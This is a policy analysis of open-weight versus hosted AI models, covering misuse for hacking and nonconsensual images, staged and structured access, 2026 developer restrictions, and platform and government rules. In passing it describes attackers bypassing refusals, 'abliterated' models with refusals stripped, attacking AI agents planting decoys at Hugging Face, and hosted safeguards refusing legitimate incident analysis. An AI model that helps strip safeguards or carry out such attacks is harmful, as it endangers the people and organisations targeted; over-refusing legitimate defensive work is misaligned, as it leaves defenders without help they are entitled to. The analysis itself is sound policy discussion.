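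The bias does not always favour downloaded models. Some providers publish reports on the abuse they find, but others say so little that misuse of their APIs can be nearly as hard to see as misuse of a downloaded model. People may also wrongly assume that an attacker known to have used DeepSeek downloaded it, because DeepSeek is known for publishing weights. The problem is smaller for sexual images, because victims and charities can find them without access to the offender's computer, though they often can't tell which model was used.

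The recorded cases seem to leave out much of the activity. Infosecurity Magazine's *ARTEX Offensive AI Tool Activity Far Exceeds Reported Campaigns* (2026) reports that the company Censys found 1,465 ARTEX control panels open to the internet in early November, although security companies had described only a handful of campaigns by then. About 650 of the panels were identical installations at two groups of addresses, so roughly 815 look distinct. Some may belong to honest testers, and only 155 of the 1,465 machines also ran another tool that Censys classes as a threat. But an ARTEX panel doesn't need to be open to the internet, and the search missed any that were properly closed off.

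Recovered files don't always cover a whole campaign either. Cimpanu (2026), in *AI-powered campaign steals 50k secrets from 400 orgs*, describes a hacker who used six AI tools while stealing passwords and keys from more than 400 organisations. The security company CloudSEK learned the details by getting into part of the attacker's infrastructure, where it recovered a log of 1.9 million lines. The log covered only ten days, and the thefts were probably still going on.

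## Choosing how much access to give, and who decides

A developer worried about misuse has options between publishing a model and withholding it. It can release a weaker version first, give a few customers access before the public, or sell the model's answers without releasing its weights. Each of these also keeps out some honest users. Hosting sites and governments can restrict access too, though mostly with less effect than the developer.

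### From staged release to structured access

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that wrote unusually fluent text for its time. OpenAI withheld the full version for fear that people would use it for spam and fake news. It published the smallest version at once, two larger ones in May and August, and the full model in November, after finding no strong evidence that anyone had misused the earlier versions. In a staged release like this one, the developer widens access in steps, with checks between them.

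The nine months gave researchers time to study the smaller versions and work on ways to detect machine-written text. But OpenAI could not stop anyone else from building a similar model, and two young researchers published their own copy of the full-size GPT-2 in August. Even if the checks found no misuse of a small model for a few months, that was weak evidence about a larger one, because people may ignore a model that isn't good enough to be worth misusing.

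Toby Shevlane's *Structured Access* (2022) proposed that developers permanently keep the model and let people use it without receiving a copy. The developer limits what each user can do through software, contracts and identity checks. These limits can stay in place indefinitely, whereas a staged release usually ends with everyone having access to the weights. The developer can also give trusted researchers deeper access than ordinary customers get.

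Solaiman's 2023 gradient of release put both ideas on one scale and made the trade-off explicit. Developers at the closed end have the most control over misuse, but the fewest outsiders can examine their models. Özcan and colleagues would have developers publish weights only after credible evidence shows that the risks can be reduced enough. When they wrote in July 2025, the industry had no common standard for this, so one company could freely publish a model that another would have considered too dangerous to release.

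### What developers held back in 2026

In 2026 several developers restricted models mainly because of the models' hacking ability. Ding and Anderson, reporting for Bloomberg in November, describe the changes at the four Chinese companies in this table. The third column shows which condition of unsafe exposure each restriction mainly affects.

| Developer | Restriction | Condition | What it leaves open |
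|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Offers Mythos Preview only to selected organisations, for defensive work | Reach | A criminal may steal or buy an approved user's login |
| OpenAI | Gives the full hacking abilities of GPT-6 Astra to a small group of testers; the public version refuses advanced requests | Reach for the full version, cost for the public one | Attackers may find ways past the refusals |
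| Tencent, Moonshot | Reduced the hacking abilities of Hy4 and Kimi K3.1 Pro before release | Capability | Users may train the abilities back in |
| Alibaba | Kept the weights of its latest flagship Qwen model | Cost | People may misuse the hosted model, or use older Qwen weights |
| Z.ai | Reviewed GLM-5.3 and warned organisations about flaws before publishing it | Difference | Some organisations won't repair the flaws in time |

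Anthropic's restriction does the most to keep criminals away from the model itself, but its value falls as other models catch up. It gave defenders roughly four months before Z.ai published GLM-5.3. It also lets one company decide which defenders get access, and a small hospital is less likely to be chosen than a large bank.

OpenAI has rated Astra's hacking ability "Critical", the highest level in its safety framework, and still sells the model to the public. It relies on refusals and filters to block attacks while allowing ordinary programming. This keeps a useful product available, but the public version's safety depends on how hard those safeguards are to bypass. OpenAI can at least repair them as attackers find weaknesses.

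Tencent and Moonshot can't do that once people have downloaded their models, so a great deal depends on how thoroughly they removed the hacking ability before release. If they only trained the models to refuse, someone will soon restore the ability in a modified copy. Xiaojian Li, who founded the AI safety firm Fangcun AI, told Ding and Anderson that removing material about attacks from the training data is a good compromise between cost and effect, though not a complete solution. Even then, any model that programs well will probably keep a good deal of its hacking ability.

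Alibaba's choice is the easiest to reverse, because it can publish the weights later if the model turns out to be harmless. Alibaba may also have had commercial reasons, since a company that keeps its weights can charge everyone who uses them. All of these companies acted around the time the Chinese government was drawing attention to the risks, so it is hard to tell how much they were responding to danger and how much to officials. Tencent's chief AI scientist, Yao Shunyu, did cite danger as a concern, saying that models' ability in hacking, and soon in biology, will reach the point where they can do real harm.

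### What restriction costs honest users

Independent researchers lose a lot when developers keep weights private. Hossain and colleagues could measure how well 21 models resist tampering because they had the weights. CAISI, the US government's testing centre, could run GLM-5.2 on its own servers without asking Z.ai. Someone who studies a hosted model sees only its answers, and the provider may change the model during the study. A provider can give researchers more access, as Shevlane suggested, but then the company chooses who gets to examine its product.

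Publishing a model's weights also lets customers choose who handles their data, which would otherwise have to go to the developer. Airbnb, for example, uses a few Chinese models, including Alibaba's Qwen for its customer-service agent. It told Reuters that it runs them only through approved US providers that keep the data separate, according to Hindustan Times' *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use*. If Alibaba had not published Qwen's weights, Airbnb would have to send its customers' messages to Alibaba or choose another model.

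Switching to open-weight models can save a lot of money. Cybernews' *Open models promise cheaper AI. But can they keep it secure?* reports that the online bank Revolut moved 2,000 engineers from Anthropic's and OpenAI's coding tools to Chinese open-weight models and cut its coding costs by 90%. That is one company's own figure, and it doesn't show whether the engineers got as much done. There is still good reason to expect lower prices, because any cloud company can host a published model and several compete to sell the same one, whereas only Anthropic and the partners it chooses can sell Claude. In a survey by the consultancy Capgemini, nearly six in ten senior executives at large companies planned to use more of these cheaper models over the next year.

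Customers of a hosted model also depend on decisions they have no part in. In June 2026 the US government used export controls to block distribution of Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5, after reports that someone had got past Fable's safeguards on hacking (Forlini, 2026, *Hugging Face says it resorted to a Chinese AI model*). Being able to withdraw a model quickly makes hosting safer, but a withdrawal is a serious problem for a company that has just built its product on that model.

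### Hugging Face's defenders and GLM-5.2

The strongest evidence that restrictions can hurt defenders comes from the break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026. The attacking agents left a log of more than 17,000 events. Hugging Face's staff wanted to know which passwords the agents had stolen, what they had damaged and which actions were decoys. Hosted models' safeguards blocked the log because it was full of attack commands and malicious code, so the staff ran GLM-5.2 on their own computers to analyze it. Hugging Face says the analysis took hours instead of the usual days.

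Several people drew broad conclusions from this. Hugging Face's Clem Delangue told Fortune that defenders in the middle of an attack can't have tools that refuse to examine malicious files. David Sacks, formerly President Trump's AI adviser, wrote that there was no reason to limit American models on tasks that Chinese ones handle without trouble. In *When Guardrails Go Wrong*, the AI researcher and teacher Ng (2026) calls it a clear example of how open models increase safety by making cyber defence easier. Hugging Face was more cautious in its own disclosure, writing that the experience was "not an argument against safety measures on hosted models" and advising defenders to have a capable model ready on their own machines before an attack.

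Hugging Face's caution seems right. The case shows that safeguards can block urgent and legitimate work, and that an open-weight model can be a good way to get around them. It is much weaker evidence that developers should publish the weights of their most capable models. The staff needed a model that could read a long log, which is easier than breaking into a company, and GLM-5.2 could do this despite being several months behind the best hosted models. The case also provides little evidence about how much open-weight models help attackers, because the attackers were unreleased OpenAI models with reduced safeguards.

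A provider could have solved part of the problem by lifting its filters for security teams it had already approved. Approval would have had to come before the incident, because the agents spread through several of Hugging Face's internal systems over a single weekend and a week-long process would have finished too late. Even with approval, the security team would have had to send another company a log containing live credentials. Staff could try to remove the credentials first, but could easily miss one among 17,000 events.

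GLM-5.2 was useful to the defenders because it would work with attack code, but that also makes it useful to criminals. Ng compares a model to a hammer and would rather make sure people use models responsibly than try to make the models safe. This works better for hosted models than for downloaded ones. Usually no one else knows what people do with a model on their own computer, so it is hard to hold them responsible for it.

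### The industry letter and Anthropic's reply

Eight days after Hugging Face's disclosure, a group of companies published Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), a letter urging the US government not to restrict open-weight models. *Open letters about AI development* (Willison, 2026) reports that Microsoft organised the letter and that 235 companies had signed it by early August. They included Nvidia, Amazon, Hugging Face and CrowdStrike, which has since reported hackers using DeepSeek. OpenAI signed late. Two days before the letter's date, *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (Axios, 2026) had described OpenAI as sharing Anthropic's concerns.

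The companies argue that open weights let small firms and universities build on advanced models without paying the highest prices, force developers to compete, and keep customers from depending on a single supplier. They also say that defenders need models as capable as the attackers' models. They acknowledge that developers lose control of published weights, but they don't think this justifies a ban. They want the government to give start-ups and researchers more computing power, and to base protections on harm that has actually occurred.

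Their most ambitious claim is that openness may be one of the most important ways to make AI safe. They point to open-source software, where many people can find and fix flaws, and note that criminals can also break into closed systems. They also argue that a few closed models would be single points of failure for everyone who relied on them.

The comparison with open-source software is only partly convincing. When a volunteer finds a flaw in an open-source program, its maintainers fix it and users install the new version to protect themselves. When a researcher finds a way to make an open-weight model help with an attack, the developer can improve the next model, but attackers have no reason to stop using the current one. Openness helps researchers understand models and build better defences into later ones, but it does little to repair a dangerous model that is already public.

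Anthropic did not sign the letter. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, published a reply three days after the letter, saying that Anthropic "has never advocated for a ban on open-weights models". He called models without dangerous capabilities a public good and, according to Quartz (2026), said that protectionist bans would not address his most serious national security concerns.

Amodei agreed with the companies about access and competition but not about defence. His main example, reported by The Next Web (2026), is that a sufficiently capable model might help someone quickly turn a virus into a pandemic weapon with widely available materials, while defences would take years. He also doubted that open weights make safeguards easier to develop, and told CBS News that the opposite seems "at least as likely". He wants mandatory safety tests for every sufficiently capable model, open or closed,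 from any country, with an exemption for less capable models from start-ups and universities. He also wants a crackdown on large-scale distillation, which the companies' letter mostly defends as an ordinary way to improve models.

Both sides stand to gain from their positions. Anthropic sells access to closed models, and Sacks has warned that safety rules could protect the largest companies from competitors. Nvidia sells chips to companies that run open-weight models, and Microsoft and Amazon rent out computers to run them on. These interests are a reason to check the arguments carefully, but they don't show which side is right.

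Neither side wants a general ban, and both admit that publication is irreversible. They mainly disagree about what should happen before a release. The companies would wait for demonstrated harm, whereas Anthropic would require tests first. Waiting may be acceptable for phishing emails but not for engineered viruses, since the first clear evidence of harm could be a pandemic. If tests were mandatory, someone would have to decide which models are "sufficiently capable" to need them, and a low threshold would burden small developers whose models add almost no risk.

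### What hosting sites can refuse

Most people get open-weight models from a hosting site, so these sites can make a model harder to find even after its developer has published it. The content policy of Hugging Face, the largest, forbids material intended to generate malicious code or gain unauthorised access to computers, according to a copy in ConductAtlas' *Platform Abuse and Security Violations*. Uploaders must take steps to reduce the risk of misuse before uploading. According to the summary in ConductAtlas' *Hugging Face Content Policy*, Hugging Face can remove files and suspend accounts, and uploaders can complain about its decisions.

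Hugging Face has removed at least one modified version of GLM-5.3 for violating this policy, according to Qazinform's *Download AI models before it's too late*, published in November 2026. The article says that a security publication drew attention to the removal in October. It also describes a blogger urging people to download several models, including the original GLM-5.3. Anyone who has the original can remove its refusals again, so taking down one modified version makes misuse only slightly harder.

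Hugging Face's enforcement also looks uneven. CBS News found more than 8,000 models on the site under the search term "abliterated", and it is hard to see why one modified model breaks the rules and thousands of others don't. Hugging Face's *Announcing our new Community Policy* (2023) called consent a core value of the policy. But in July 2026 a European watchdog found that seven of nine leading image tools on the site would undress a woman when plainly asked, and that only 3% of the tools had any moderation (Stan, 2026, *Hugging Face hosts the AI that undresses people, report finds*).

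Sites that host AI projects find general models particularly hard to judge. GitHub, where developers share code, bans AI projects designed for or promoting sexual images of people without their consent, and looks at how a project is set up and advertised. This will catch an app that offers to undress classmates, but it will miss a general image generator that does the same thing when asked, unless its maker advertises that use.

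When one site bans a model, users can move it to another. In 2025 Civitai, a site for sharing image models, banned models of real people after pressure from the companies that process its payments. It gave uploaders a short time before removing the models. 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People* reports that users organised to save them and uploaded more than 5,000 to Hugging Face. The payment companies had more influence over Civitai than the women in the pictures did, but they couldn't remove the copies on users' computers.

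Sites could instead check the people who upload models. Solaiman, who proposed the gradient, now directs public policy at Hugging Face. Clubic's *Hugging Face : les cyberattaques pourraient menacer les IA open source* reports her fear that repeated attacks will force open platforms to restrict access. If only verified members could publish models, independent researchers and hobbyists would find it harder to take part. Hugging Face has strengthened its monitoring and network controls to avoid such restrictions, but Solaiman acknowledges that some platforms can't afford these measures.

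### What governments require

As of December 2026, the European Union has binding rules for the most capable open-weight models, China has draft rules, with temporary registration already in force, and the US federal government mostly supports publication. None of the three has a general ban on publishing powerful weights.

The EU's AI Act exempts developers of free and open models from some paperwork, unless the model poses what the Act calls systemic risk. The Act presumes this risk if training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. The developer must then test the model, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft, whether or not it publishes the weights. These duties have applied to new models since August 2025, and under the Act's timetable the European Commission could begin fining developers a year later. Özcan and colleagues explain that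 the voluntary code accompanying the Act encourages developers of open-weight models to focus on safeguards and documentation before release, because they can hardly monitor the models afterwards.

China's Ministry of Commerce published a draft on 16 October 2026 that would add 23 AI technologies to the country's list of controlled exports. EconoTimes' *China Proposes AI Cyber Export Controls as GLM-5.3 Weights Go Public* (2026) reports that the draft would prohibit exports of technology for generating malicious code and restrict exports of technology for discovering vulnerabilities. A ministry spokesperson said that criminals or other hostile groups could use such tools against critical infrastructure, defence and government systems, according to Global Times' *China’s proposed AI tech export controls aim to ensure safety*.

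The draft also covers the weights of large general models. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) says a company would need an export licence for a model that crosses any one of three thresholds:

- at least 10^26 operations in training
- at least two trillion parameters
- a place among the world's top ten on measures such as performance, use or safety

According to ChinaTalk, the largest Chinese models had used about 2 × 10^25 operations by October, which is above the EU's threshold but far below China's. Four Chinese models, including Kimi K3, exceeded the parameter threshold. A developer could stay below it by making its next model slightly smaller, but if the reduction were small enough, the model would still be about as useful to an attacker. The top-ten test is harder to avoid, but its results are also harder to predict because ranking bodies often disagree.

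The draft is less strict about open models than these thresholds suggest. The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* reports that technology already in the public domain would be exempt, and that exports involving open-source AI could get automatic licences. Foreign customers could also keep using restricted models through apps and websites. EconoTimes' *China Drafts Controls on 23 AI Technologies, Separates Service Access* (2026) describes this as a distinction between transferring technology and providing access, which is close to the difference between releasing a model's weights and hosting it. Because the draft leaves out hosted services, its rule on large models wouldn't stop a foreign hacker from using one through an API.

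The ministries allowed a month for comments, and in November the ban was still a draft. The requirement to register certain exports has applied since 16 October. ChinaTalk warns that the exemption for public technology gives companies a reason to rush out large models before the rule becomes final. If they do, a rule meant to improve safety would lead to more releases with less testing.

The US government has been friendlier to open-weight models than to closed ones. After an executive order in June 2026, the White House prepared a voluntary scheme for checking the hacking ability of advanced models. Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett (2026) report in *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* that, according to three people familiar with the plan, it would exempt open-weight models. Reuters has since reported that the administration told leading developers the same. On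 24 November a White House official restated the administration's "strong support" for open-weight models, The Straits Times reported in *Jensen Huang’s return to Nvidia brings open-weight AI debate to forefront*.

Exempting open-weight models from government checks made some sense when they were much weaker than closed models, and it spares small developers an extra burden. But open-weight models now trail closed ones by only about four months in hacking ability, and unlike closed models, they can't be withdrawn after release. This makes the exemption hard to justify on safety grounds.

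American officials worry more about where open-weight models come from. They have considered making companies disclose their use of Chinese models, and two Republican committee chairs in the House of Representatives want to bar government agencies and contractors from using them. As of late November, the government had not restricted Chinese AI companies. Such rules might reduce American dependence on China, but they would not stop criminals from downloading DeepSeek's models.

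### Why a rule can't reach copies people already have

A ban on publishing a model's weights works only if they haven't been published yet. A government can order a developer to stop offering a model, but the order doesn't remove copies that other people have already downloaded. The European Commission can order a recall of a model, which is useful when the provider hosts it but mostly symbolic when thousands of people have the weights.

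A government could also order the people who have copies to delete them. Suppose 50,000 people have downloaded a model and 99% of them obey. That leaves 500 copies, and any one of them is enough to put the model back online. The people who refuse are also more likely to want the model for something illegal.

Announcing a rule can lead to more copying. The Civitai users saved their models because they knew the ban was coming. In November 2026, a rumour that Hugging Face might shut down led bloggers to recommend that people store models they couldn't yet run. A government that gives months of notice before a ban, as fair lawmaking usually requires, also gives everyone time to save copies.

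Rules can still apply to businesses. A court can order a cloud company to stop renting out a model, or an app store to stop selling an app built on it. This can prevent some misuse, because many people who would misuse a convenient website won't set up a model themselves. Governments can also punish people for harmful acts, whichever tool they used. A rule that comes too late for one model can apply to the next, which will usually be more capable.

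How much the old copies matter depends on the type of harm. A model that finds software flaws becomes less useful as developers fix the flaws it can find and people install the fixes. But an image generator from 2022 can still make a fake nude from a photograph taken today, and the woman in the photograph has no similar way to protect herself.
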